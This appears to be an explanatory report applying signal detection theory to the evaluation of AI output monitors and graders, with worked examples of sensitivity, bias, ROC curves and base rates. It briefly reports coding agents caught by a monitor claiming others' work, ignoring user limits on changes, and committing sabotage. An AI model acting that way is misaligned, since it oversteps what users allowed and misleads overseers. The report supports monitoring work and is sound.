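# Separating sensitivity from response bias when evaluating AI output monitors and human graders

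## Background: two kinds of error and the two quantities behind them

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well a detector tells two kinds of thing apart and how readily it reports one of them. The detector can be a person, a medical test or a computer program. Psychologists adopted the theory in the 1950s to study hearing and sight, and it applies with little change to the people and programs that check AI output.

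Monitors do some of this checking. They are automated detectors that read a model's outputs, its written reasoning or its internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) and give a score or a verdict. OpenAI, for example, monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, the monitor rates the severity of an agent's behaviour from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly read the transcripts rated 3 or 4. The behaviour it caught included agents treating existing work as their own and agents ignoring a user's limits on what they could change.

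A grader is a person or a language model that judges whether an output is acceptable. A language model in this role is called a judge. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a comparison of the two kinds of grader. OpenAI had a language model with web access identify factual errors in answers to ordinary ChatGPT prompts, then asked people to assess the same claims independently. The people and the model agreed on 75% of the claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

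The people may have caught fewer errors because they were worse at telling true claims from false ones. Or they may have told them apart about as well as the model, but wanted more proof before calling a claim wrong. An agreement rate of 75% is consistent with both explanations, which call for different remedies. People need better tools or more time if they can't see the errors, and a different instruction if they see them but don't flag them.

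### Four outcomes and two rates

An output is "bad" if it has the fault the detector is meant to find, such as deception, harm or a plain mistake, and "good" otherwise. Flagging an output means giving the verdict that it is bad. Every verdict has one of four outcomes.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is bad** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is good** | False alarm | Correct pass |

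(Psychologists call a correct pass a "correct rejection", because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is there. For an output that a reviewer has just approved, the phrase is confusing.)

Two numbers are enough to describe the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of bad outputs that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good outputs that it flags. The miss rate is 1 − H, and the rate of correct passes is 1 − F.

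In medicine and machine learning, "sensitivity" is another name for the hit rate, also called "recall" or the "true positive rate". This report uses the word as signal detection theory does, to mean how well a detector tells bad outputs from good ones, regardless of where it sets its threshold for flagging them.

A hit rate is nearly worthless as a measure of ability without a false-alarm rate. Wixted's encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) gives the example of a person who studies 25 faces and then, shown the same 25 again, says "yes, I saw that one" every time. The person could have an excellent memory, or could have total amnesia and a habit of saying yes. Only a test that includes new faces can distinguish these possibilities, and Wixted calls leaving them out "a surprisingly common mistake". Testing a monitor only on bad outputs has the same flaw, because a program that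 flags everything would get a perfect score.

### Two reviewers with the same accuracy

Even when a test includes both good and bad outputs, a single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error a reviewer tends to make. Suppose two reviewers each read 100 bad answers and 100 good ones. Reviewer A flags 80 of the bad answers and 20 of the good ones, while Reviewer B flags 98 and 38. A is right 160 times out of 200 (80 hits and 80 correct passes), and so is B (98 hits and 62 correct passes), so both are 80% accurate.

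On the standard model, B is better than A at telling bad answers from good. Sensitivity, written d' (pronounced "d prime"), is about 1.68 for A and about 2.36 for B. Response bias, written c, is 0 for A, which is neutral, and about −0.87 for B, which means B is quick to flag. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, B would catch 88% of the bad answers and flag 12% of the good ones, which would raise B's accuracy to about 88%. A's threshold is already neutral, so moving it would lower A's accuracy, and A can improve only by getting better at telling bad answers from good.

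Accuracy can also mislead by differing between people whose sensitivity is about the same. Wixted compares a participant with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 to one with H = 0.98 and F = 0.50. Both have a d' of about 2, and they differ only in how readily they say yes. But their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of item, is 84% and 74%, and a researcher might well conclude from those scores that the second person has a worse memory.

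Confusing sensitivity with response bias has caused practical problems. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in their response bias, although one might naturally guess that tired eyes see less. A remedy for a change in bias would not fix a loss of sensitivity. The paper also describes radiologists in the 1940s who classified the same X-rays differently. The profession found this disturbing and mysterious until researchers traced part of the disagreement to different response biases. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images once with a low bar for suspicion, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high bar.

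### A model of the evidence

Signal detection theory began with radar. In the early 1950s, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group worked out the mathematics of ideal signal detection, and Wilson Tanner, David Green and John Swets applied it to human perception (Acoustics Today, 2021). Green and Swets set out the theory in their influential 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (psychophysics is the study of how physical stimuli give rise to sensations). Swets later played a large part in bringing the method into medical diagnosis, according to *John Swets*, an award profile from the Association for Psychological Science.

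Signal detection theory assumes that a detector combines everything it notices about an answer into a single quantity, the strength of the evidence that the answer is bad. A human reviewer, for example, may notice an odd citation, a number that seems too round, and a claim that clashes with something half-remembered. Bad answers produce stronger evidence on average, but the evidence varies among both good and bad answers, so some good ones look suspicious and some bad ones look fine. On this view, a reviewer who flags a good answer does so because it looked suspicious, not because they guessed at random.

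A researcher can only infer a person's evidence from their verdicts, but can observe a monitor's evidence directly if the monitor gives a score, because the score is the evidence.

In the simplest model, the evidence follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) for good outputs and another for bad outputs, with the same spread but a higher mean. The scale is arbitrary, so we can set the mean for good outputs to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The mean for bad outputs is then d', the detector's sensitivity. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the detector can't tell good outputs from bad ones. At d' = 2 the curves overlap a little, and at d' = 4 hardly at all.

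The detector also needs a rule for turning evidence into a verdict. It flags whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed amount, the threshold, which can be called k. The false-alarm rate is the part of the good curve that lies to the right of k, and the hit rate is the part of the bad curve that lies to the right of k. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Because the curve is symmetrical, the share above k equals the share below −k, and so

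F = Φ(−k)

H = Φ(d' − k)

In an experiment the researcher knows H and F and wants d' and k. The way back is the function z, which is Φ in reverse: it takes a share and gives the point on the bell curve below which that share lies. Thus z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets and statistics packages have it built in. Applied to the two equations above, it gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

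d' = z(H) − z(F)

The average of the two z-scores is d'/2 − k, which is the distance from the threshold up to the midpoint between the curves. With the sign turned round, it is the usual measure of response bias, the criterion c:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When the threshold is exactly at the midpoint, c = 0. If the threshold is to the left of the midpoint, c is negative and the detector flags more often, and if it is to the right, c is positive and the detector flags less often.

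For reviewer A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d' is 1.68 and c is 0. A's threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean for good answers, halfway to the mean for bad ones. For reviewer B, z(0.98) is 2.05 and z(0.38) is −0.31, so d' is 2.36. B's threshold is 0.31, which is 0.87 below the midpoint of 1.18, so c is −0.87.

Anyone who compares published values of c should check how the author defines it. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, so that a negative value means reluctance to say yes. Wixted's printed formula also omits it, although his text treats a negative c as readiness to say yes. Other authors use a different zero point. In the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy measures the criterion from the mean of the noise curve, which here would be the curve for good outputs. In his worked example, an observer has 47 hits in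 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials, which gives a criterion of 0.385. Measured from the midpoint between the two curves, the same observer's c is −0.20. The observer leans slightly towards yes, although Landy's positive value could be mistaken for caution.

Recent work on language models uses the version with the minus sign. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies both formulas to the question of when a model should act. It counts acting when the model should as a hit and acting when it shouldn't as a false alarm, and a positive c again means a conservative model.

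z(1) and z(0) are infinite, so a detector that catches every bad output in a test has no finite z(H) and usually no usable d'. OpenAI, for example, reports 100.0% recall for its severity monitor on one set of sabotage transcripts and 99.1% on another. The usual remedy is a small correction. Wixted replaces a perfect score on N items with (N − 0.5)/N, so 25 out of 25 becomes 0.98. Stanislaw and Todorov also describe a "loglinear" correction, which adds half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts and one trial to each total, whether or not the rates are extreme.

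Neither correction adds information beyond the test results. Under Wixted's rule, a detector that catches all of 25 bad outputs gets a z(H) of 2.05, and one that catches all of 250 gets 2.88. The d' of a detector that never misses therefore depends partly on the number of bad outputs in the test set, so it seems wise to treat such values as rough.

### Moving only the threshold

Sensitivity and response bias are worth separating because one can change while the other stays the same. The table shows reviewers A and B at the same five thresholds, with d' fixed at 1.68 for A and 2.36 for B. The accuracy figures are for equal numbers of bad and good answers.

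| Response bias c | A: H | A: F | A: accuracy | B: H | B: F | B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.87 (ready to flag) | 0.96 | 0.51 | 72% | 0.98 | 0.38 | 80% |
| −0.50 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 77% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.88 | 0.12 | 88% |
| +0.50 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 77% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 85% |
| +0.87 (reluctant to flag) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 72% | 0.62 | 0.02 | 80% |

For each reviewer, raising the threshold lowers both H and F. Only reducing the overlap between the curves would give more hits and fewer false alarms at once. B is the better reviewer at every threshold. At A's false-alarm rate of 20%, B would catch 94% of the bad answers. To match B's 98% hit rate, A would have to flag 64% of the good ones. In the bottom row, B is as reluctant to flag answers as the original B was eager to. Accuracy is again 80%, but B now misses 38 of every 100 bad answers instead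 of 2.

Each pair of H and F is an operating point. On a plot with H on the vertical axis and F on the horizontal, changing the threshold moves the operating point along a curve from the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. This is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A detector that can't tell bad from good lies on the diagonal, where H equals F. Greater sensitivity pushes the curve towards the top left corner. As Landy explains, discriminability determines which curve the detector is on, and bias determines where on that curve it operates.

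The whole curve is easy to get for a monitor that outputs scores, because an evaluator can try every cut-off on the same data. It takes more work with people, because an experimenter has to ask them to be strict in one session and lenient in the next, or collect graded answers instead of a yes or no. A scale with r grades gives r − 1 operating points, one for each possible cut-off between grades, so OpenAI's five severity levels would give four.

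Two of those four cut-offs appear in the GPT-5.5 card. OpenAI labelled 63 transcripts as borderline cases of severity 3. Its monitor caught 69% of them with the cut-off at 3 and 98.2% with the cut-off at 2. The gap was wider when OpenAI tested for unfamiliar misbehaviour by deleting a category's description from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then gave 95% of the severity 3 cases at least a 2, but gave fewer than half of them a 3.

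The hit rate rises sharply in each comparison without any improvement in the monitor's ability, since the monitor and the transcripts stay the same. Some increase was inevitable because a lower cut-off can only add flags. Judging the lower cut-off also requires knowing how many harmless transcripts it would send to the reviewers, but OpenAI's discussion gives no false-alarm rate for either figure. OpenAI says it is building further stages to pick out the unusual cases among transcripts scored 1 or 2, much like the radiologists' second look.

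A bias is not necessarily a fault. The neutral threshold is best when bad and good outputs are equally common and both errors are equally harmful, which is rarely the case outside an experiment. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener, for whom a false alarm means a closer search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss can mean a bomb on a plane. The harm from a miss is a reason to set a low threshold, but the rarity of bombs is a reason to set a high one. Landy cites evidence that people are bad at finding the right setting when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Reviewer B's eagerness might be right for a job in which a missed answer does serious harm. The measure c describes the policy a reviewer is following, which somebody can then compare with the policy they wanted.

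### Youden's J and the area under the curve

Evaluations of AI monitors often report one of two other summaries instead of d' and c, and these behave quite differently when the threshold changes.

Youden's J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, H − F, at one threshold. On the ROC plot it is the height of the operating point above the diagonal. With equal numbers of bad and good outputs, accuracy is (J + 1)/2. Psychologists have long used J as a "corrected" hit rate, but subtracting F only partly corrects for a readiness to flag. Reviewers A and B both have a J of 0.60, for example, but B's would rise to 0.76 at a neutral threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov list J, along with the proportion of correct answers, among the measures that mix sensitivity with response bias.

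AUROC is the area under the whole ROC curve. It is 0.5 for a detector whose curve is the diagonal and 1 for a perfect detector. It equals the chance that a random bad output gets a higher score than a random good one.

Landy gives a short proof that the area under the curve equals the chance that a bad output has stronger evidence against it than a good one. Landy divides the area into thin horizontal strips, one for each position of the threshold. The height of a strip is the share of bad outputs whose evidence falls right at that threshold. Its width, from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot, is 1 − F, the share of good outputs whose evidence falls below the threshold. Height times width is therefore the chance that a bad output falls at the threshold and a good one falls below it. Adding up the strips gives the total area, which is the chance that the bad output has the stronger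 evidence at any threshold.

With bell curves of equal spread, AUROC follows directly from d'. The difference between the evidence for one bad and one good output has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2, and the bad output wins whenever the difference is above zero. Hence

AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

This gives an area of 0.88 for reviewer A and 0.95 for reviewer B, so the area distinguishes the two reviewers, while accuracy and J do not. It does not measure B's threshold. A detector can have an excellent AUROC and still flag far too much or far too little, because the area covers every threshold, including those nobody will use.

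The formula also works in reverse. *Represented but misread* (2026), which treats language models as detectors of AI-written text, computes sensitivity (d') from the area under the curve as √2 · z(AUROC), so the result doesn't depend on the model's threshold. It measures bias (c) separately, at the threshold where the model switches from one answer to the other.

The area requires no assumption about the shape of the evidence distributions, which is why Wixted recommends it over d' for many applied purposes. A d' computed from a single pair of H and F depends on the evidence following bell curves with equal spread. If the evidence varies more for bad outputs than for good ones, moving only the threshold will change the measured d'.

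## When the measured sensitivity depends on the threshold

Bad outputs probably vary more than good ones. One wrong answer may cite a court case that never happened and another may have a single digit out of place, while correct answers to the same question look much alike. The evidence of error would then have a wider spread as well as a higher mean for bad answers than for good ones, so the measured d' would change with the threshold.

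Psychologists test whether measured sensitivity depends on the threshold by changing what observers gain from each answer, or how common the signals are, while keeping the stimuli the same. *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* (Kornbrot, 2005) reports that sensitivity stayed constant in a very large number of perception and memory experiments that compared separate conditions this way. But when experimenters collected confidence ratings and treated each rating as a possible threshold, sensitivity generally varied somewhat with the rating. So d' and c are only approximately independent, and the approximation can be poor for some detectors.

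### Unequal spread and the slope of the z-ROC

Keep the mean for good outputs at 0 and their standard deviation at 1, but let the evidence for bad outputs have a mean of m and a standard deviation of σ. A threshold at k then gives

F = Φ(−k)

H = Φ((m − k)/σ)

Taking z-scores and writing z(F) in place of −k gives

z(H) = m/σ + (1/σ) · z(F)

This is a straight line, so the operating points of such a detector fall on a line when z(H) is plotted against z(F). The plot is the z-ROC. Its slope, s, is 1/σ, the spread of the evidence for good outputs divided by the spread for bad ones. A slope of 1 means equal spreads, and a slope below 1 means that bad outputs vary more. Subtracting z(F) from both sides shows what happens to d':

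d' = m/σ − (1 − s) · z(F)

The threshold drops out only if s is 1. If s is below 1, a stricter threshold makes z(F) more negative and d' larger.

If a monitor's line is z(H) = 1.2 + 0.6 z(F), its evidence for bad outputs has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.67. The table shows this monitor at four thresholds.

| False-alarm rate F | Hit rate H | Measured d' | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|
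| 0.01 | 0.42 | 2.13 | 1.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.86 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.76 | 1.54 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.20 | −0.60 |

If the monitor's operators relaxed the threshold so that the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 20%, d' would fall by about 0.6, and they might wrongly conclude that the monitor had become worse. A larger test would make them more confident in that conclusion. With 1,000 bad and 1,000 good outputs at each threshold, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14, so the fall would be significant by any ordinary test.

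The measure d_a avoids this by using both spreads. It divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, which in terms of the z-ROC is

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × intercept

The intercept is m/σ, the value of z(H) where F is one half. For this monitor, d_a is about 1.46 at every threshold. When the spreads are equal, d_a equals d'. Replacing d' with d_a in the formula for the area gives AUROC = Φ(d_a/√2), or about 0.85 here. Kornbrot describes another summary, d'e, the value of d' where the line crosses the neutral threshold. For this monitor it is 1.50, so the choice of summary makes little difference here.

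### Comparing two detectors from one point each

Suppose a second monitor has equal spreads and a d' of 1.80. The first monitor seems more sensitive than the second when tested at a false-alarm rate of 1% (2.13 against 1.80), but less sensitive when tested at 20% (1.54 against 1.80). An evaluator therefore can't tell which monitor is better from one operating point for each.

The disagreement here also reflects a real difference between the monitors, because their ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 7%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the first monitor catches 42% of bad outputs and the second catches 30%. At 20%, the first catches 76% and the second catches 83%. The second monitor has the larger area under the curve (0.90 against 0.85), but a team that can tolerate very few false alarms should still prefer the first. d_a removes the threshold's effect on the measurement, but a single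 number for each monitor can't show that the better monitor changes with the false-alarm rate.

Psychologists have looked for a measure that needs only one operating point and makes no assumption about the evidence. The best known is A', which estimates the area under the curve from triangles drawn around the point. It still depends on an assumption, because many curves pass through one point and estimating an area requires choosing among them. Verde, Macmillan and Rotello (2006), in *Measures of sensitivity based on a single hit rate and false alarm*, compared the accuracy, precision and robustness of A', d' and another estimate of the area. *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures* used large simulations to study how often such measures lead researchers to report a difference in sensitivity that doesn't exist. The risk is greatest when two conditions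 differ in bias and the evidence isn't distributed as the measure assumes.

An unsteady threshold causes a different problem by making a grader seem less sensitive than they are. Kornbrot points out that the measured spreads include any variation in the threshold, and that a simple yes-or-no experiment can't separate this from variation in the evidence. A monitor with a fixed cut-off has no threshold variation, but a tired or distracted person probably does. If a grader's true d' is 2 and their threshold varies with a standard deviation of 1, their measured d' will be about 1.41.

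Pooling graders' verdicts has a similar effect. If two graders both have a d' of 2, but one sets the threshold at the mean for good outputs and the other at the mean for bad outputs, their pooled verdicts have a hit rate of 74%, a false-alarm rate of 26% and a d' of only 1.28. It therefore seems better to calculate each grader's sensitivity before averaging.

### Detectors that make no errors

When hit or false-alarm rates are extreme, d' also depends on the size of the test. The tails of a bell curve never reach zero, so no finite threshold has all the bad outputs above it. This is why z(1) is infinite and z(0) is minus infinity. A perfect test result doesn't imply a perfect detector, because a monitor that misses 2% of bad outputs has about a 60% chance of catching all 25 in a small test.

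The log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, keeps d' finite but makes its largest possible value depend on the number of outputs. A monitor that makes no errors gets these values:

| Bad and good outputs in the test | Largest measurable d' |
|---|---|
| 10 of each | 3.38 |
| 25 of each | 4.14 |
| 100 of each | 5.16 |
| 1,000 of each | 6.58 |

Sample size can change which monitor scores higher. A monitor that makes no errors on 25 bad and 25 good outputs scores 4.14, while one that makes ten misses and ten false alarms on 1,000 of each scores about 4.62. The second result is good evidence that the monitor is very sensitive, but the first monitor was tested on too few outputs to show whether it is better or worse.

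The correction also affects c when the test has many more good outputs than bad ones, as tests for rare misbehaviour often do. A monitor that makes no errors on 25 bad and 1,000 good outputs gets a c of about +0.61. This makes it seem reluctant to flag, but the value depends only on the two counts.

In *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, Brown and White call the usual corrections arbitrary and calculate how a range of them change the distribution of the estimates. When a detector makes no errors, the raw counts are more informative than d'.

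d' still has a ceiling when it is estimated from the area under the curve. *Represented but misread* caps the area slightly below 1, and the cap depends on the size of the smaller class. With 100 texts in that class the largest possible d' is 3.64, and with 748 it is 4.54. With 100 texts in each class, the log-linear correction gives a ceiling of 5.16, so two near-perfect detectors can have very different values of d' only because their evaluators used different methods. For classifiers close to the ceiling, the paper reports the area instead of d'.

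### When changing a setting changes the outputs

Experiments on language models raise a further difficulty. An experimenter may intend to move only the threshold but also change the evidence.

Cacioli treated small language models as detectors of their own correct answers in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) and in an earlier analysis of much of the same data. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, from 0.1 to 2.0. Temperature controls how freely a model picks less probable words. The evidence was the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability it assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer.

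In this work, "signal" means a correct answer, so a hit is a correct answer with confidence above the cut-off. Comparing the results with those of a monitor that looks for bad answers requires reversing the sign of c and replacing the slope s with 1/s. AUROC and d_a stay the same.

In the earlier analysis, from March 2026, which covered three models and 168,000 trials, temperature changed both sensitivity and the criterion. The hypothesis was that temperature would act like a change of payoff in a human experiment and move only the criterion. From the lowest temperature to the highest, AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81 for an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 and from 0.62 to 0.76 for Mistral. The criterion moved from an extreme readiness to count answers as correct to a slightly less extreme one, and accuracy fell in every condition.

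Raising a model's temperature changes the answers that the evidence is about, whereas people offered more money for hits still see the same pictures. More of the model's answers are wrong, and some of the new errors are presumably improbable word choices whose low confidence makes them easy to tell from correct answers. Sensitivity can therefore rise without the model learning anything, even while it gets worse at the task. The same caution applies when a monitor's d' changes after developers update the model it watches, since the new model may simply make more obvious mistakes.

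The March analysis also found z-ROC slopes of 0.52 to 0.84, which means confidence varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones. A plausible reason is that a model has learned some answers thoroughly and gets others right with little confidence.

These slopes look less secure now. Cacioli's later paper adds a fourth model, bringing the total to 224,000 trials. Its July 2026 revision also corrects the program that marked the answers. The old program rejected many right answers because they were inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. At a temperature of 1, the slopes on the main set of questions now range from 0.78 to 1.18. The base version of Llama 3, which has no instruction tuning, is at the top of that range, so its confidence varies more among wrong answers than among right ones.

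The new marking explains little of the change, since the slopes were already between 0.81 and 1.18 in the previous version. The change more likely came from how the two analyses divided the confidence scale. The March analysis used steps of equal width, which left some nearly empty at low temperatures and inflated d_a for Mistral. The later analysis put the boundaries at quantiles, so each step held a similar share of the answers.

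Readers can check reported values of d_a and AUROC against each other with the formula AUROC = Φ(d_a/√2). In March, Mistral had a d_a of 1.97 at a temperature of 1, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, but the reported AUROC was 0.71. The revised values, a d_a of 1.12 and an AUROC of 0.79, are consistent with the formula.

The effect of temperature on sensitivity also looks smaller in the later paper. Cacioli measures how much a model's confidence reveals about whether its answer is right, as a share of the total uncertainty. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, that share barely changed for three of the four models, but for the base version of Llama 3 it rose markedly as accuracy fell. The later paper doesn't refute the earlier result, because it uses a different measure and a narrower range of temperatures, but the base model is now the only clear case of the effect.

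### When only the prompt changes

*Represented but misread* is a cleaner test because the texts stayed the same. Six open-weight models, each in a base version and a version further trained as an assistant, judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The study changed the order of the two possible answers and, separately, added a sentence saying that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Both changes should affect only the bias. AI texts were the signal, so a hit was an AI text that the model called AI.

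The study calculates d' from the area under the curve, using the model's graded preference between the two answers. Any change in d' beyond small numerical differences therefore means that the prompt changed how the model ranked the texts.

| Change to the prompt | Average change in c | Average change in d' |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts raised from 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Order of the two answers reversed | 0.78 | 0.16 |
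| Sentence about the share added | 0.42 | 0.13 |

(The averages ignore the direction of each change.)

Raising the stated share moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share, so the criterion could not move. d' changed in no consistent direction, although the confidence interval for the change excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a fair test, while d' did so in only three.

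On this evidence, signal detection theory describes the models fairly well. But a change of 0.14 in d' is not negligible compared with the study's main result, which is that assistant training lowers d' by 0.34 on average. The study therefore averages d' over both answer orders and compares versions of a model only on identical prompts.

The criterion depended on both the model and the prompt. The base model OLMo 2 labeled 89% of a set of short chat messages as AI when the answer options were in one order and none when they were in the other. An evaluator who tried only one order would badly misjudge the model's bias.

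The graded preferences suggest why d' moved. If the share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, the odds that a text is AI-written increase sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1. An ideal observer would add the natural logarithm of 16, about 2.77, to the log-odds for every text. This leaves the order of the texts unchanged, so only the bias changes.

The base models added only 0.18 to 1.40 on average, but nearly the same amount to each text. According to Kornbrot, people also usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. After assistant training, five of the six models added more than the ideal observer, between 3.67 and 10.93, and the amount varied much more from text to text. Uneven shifts can change the order of the texts, and therefore d'. The size of the shift also depended on wording. For the trained version of Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence gave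 the share of human texts first.

### Measuring bias on a fixed scale

The criterion's zero point moves with the test set, a problem d' does not have. In the equal-spread model, c is k − d'/2, where k is the threshold. Suppose a monitor has its threshold at 1.5, and one test has blatant bad outputs with a mean of 3 while another has subtle ones with a mean of 1. The good outputs are the same in both. c is 0 on the first test and +1 on the second, so the monitor seems neutral on the first and reluctant to flag outputs on the second, although its threshold and its false-alarm rate of 7% haven't changed.

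*Sensitivity or Criterion?*, from October 2026, tries to solve this for models that decide whether to act. It asks whether using a tool would be wise in some physical situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule calculates how much closer the tool would bring the room to its normal state, on a scale from −3 to +3. This number is the evidence for acting, and it is the same for every model. The paper then fits a curve to how often a model answers yes:

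P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(E − τ)))

E is the evidence. The slope a replaces d', and the crossing point τ, where the curve reaches one half, replaces c. A positive τ means that the model is cautious and requires more evidence than the rule does. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 21 models in the paper had a well-determined τ, and it was positive for 18 of them.

The scale makes the direction of a bias comparable across models, but the paper recommends reading τ only by its sign and rank, which seems right. The models' answers depended on whether an action helped and hardly at all on how much, so a simple step fits them as well as the curve does. In nine of the 21 models, the rate of yes answers never reached one half, so τ is an extrapolation. τ also has a correlation of 0.999 with c/d', so a model that becomes more sensitive while its c stays the same will get a τ closer to zero.

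A model's apparent caution can also come partly from a preference for the word "no". The paper separated this preference from caution by asking reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. The preference explained most of the bias in four of 16 models, and the other 12 were still cautious after accounting for it.

### What verdicts, ratings and scores permit

If a detector gives only verdicts, an evaluator has one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. These give a d' and a c, but can't show whether the assumption of equal spreads is true. The evaluator can at least check how much a conclusion depends on it, by calculating d_a for a range of slopes with the formula

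d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s · z(F))

For reviewer A of the earlier example, with 80% hits and 20% false alarms, d_a stays between 1.63 and 1.68 for any slope from 0.6 to 1.4. For reviewer B, with 98% and 38%, it falls from 2.71 to 2.04 over the same range. B is still the better reviewer at every slope in that range, and would fall behind A only at a slope of about 2. The method is less reassuring for the monitor with the 1% false-alarm rate, whose d_a falls from 2.13 to 1.46 when the assumed slope goes from 1 to 0.6.

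Collecting verdicts at several thresholds is better, because two operating points determine a line and a third can test whether it is straight. But asking a language model for stricter or more lenient verdicts may change its ranking of the outputs as well as its threshold.

Confidence ratings give several points from a single session. In an experiment Kornbrot describes, observers chose between two answers and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. Together, the answer and rating form a 200-point scale from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. The resulting z-ROC gives estimates of s and d_a. A bend in the line may mean that the evidence doesn't follow bell curves, or that people use the extreme ratings less consistently than the middle ones. The slope also depends on the curve that the researcher assumes. Kornbrot fitted both bell curves and the similar logistic distribution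 to data from four observers. The two fit about equally well, but the logistic version came closer to equal spreads.

Full scores are the most informative, because the evaluator can calculate AUROC without assuming the shape of the score distributions and read off the hit rate at whatever false-alarm rate matters. In 23 of 36 conditions in *Represented but misread*, for example, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the verdicts alone would have revealed almost nothing about what it could distinguish. The graded preferences showed that some of these models ranked the texts in the wrong order, rating human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, which a shifted threshold can't cause. To measure response bias, the evaluator also needs the cut-off that the detector will use.

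## Base rates: what a flag means and how often the behaviour occurs

An evaluator calculates the hit rate from bad outputs alone and the false-alarm rate from good outputs alone, so neither depends on how common bad outputs are. The evaluator can therefore test a monitor on equal numbers of bad and good outputs, even if the model it will watch almost never misbehaves. But the people who use a monitor usually want to know how likely a flagged output is to be bad, or how often the model misbehaves, and both depend on how common bad outputs are.

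### What a flag means

Let p be the base rate, the share of all outputs that are bad. Bad outputs that the monitor flags make up a share pH of the total, and good outputs that it flags make up (1 − p)F. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are bad, is therefore

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. It is easier to use in terms of odds:

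odds that a flagged output is bad = p/(1 − p) × H/F

A monitor with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has an H/F of 95, so a flag multiplies the odds that the behaviour occurred by 95, whatever the base rate. The table shows the result at four base rates.

| Base rate | Hits per million outputs | False alarms per million outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
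| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

This monitor is very sensitive, with a d' of about 4 in every row. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would still read about 106 flagged outputs for each bad one they found.

Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in use unless the base rates happen to match. A developer who tests this monitor on equal numbers of bad and good outputs will measure a precision of 99%, which means odds of about 95 to 1 that a flagged output is bad. On a balanced test set, these odds equal H/F. Multiplying them by the expected odds of a bad output in use gives the precision to expect there, expressed as odds.

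Precision also falls when the monitored model improves. If new training cuts misbehaviour from 1 in 100 outputs to 1 in 1,000, precision drops from 49% to about 9%, although the monitor works as well as before. Reviewers who see only the flags could easily conclude that the monitor had got worse.

For half the flags to be correct, F has to be about as low as the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n good outputs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that F is below roughly 3/n, so demonstrating that rate would take about 32,000 good outputs without a false alarm. If the monitor were tested on only 1,000 good outputs and raised no false alarms, F could still be 0.3%, which would make precision only 3%.

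The false-alarm rate F and the base rate must also refer to the same unit. Suppose a monitor checks each of the 50 steps in an agent's transcript and has a false-alarm rate of 1% per step. If its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless transcripts.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US Department of Energy has used polygraph tests, or lie detectors, to screen employees for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the evidence for such tests and calculates what would happen if 10,000 employees took one and 10 of them were spies, assuming an accuracy index (another name for AUROC) of 0.90.

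| | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| High threshold | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

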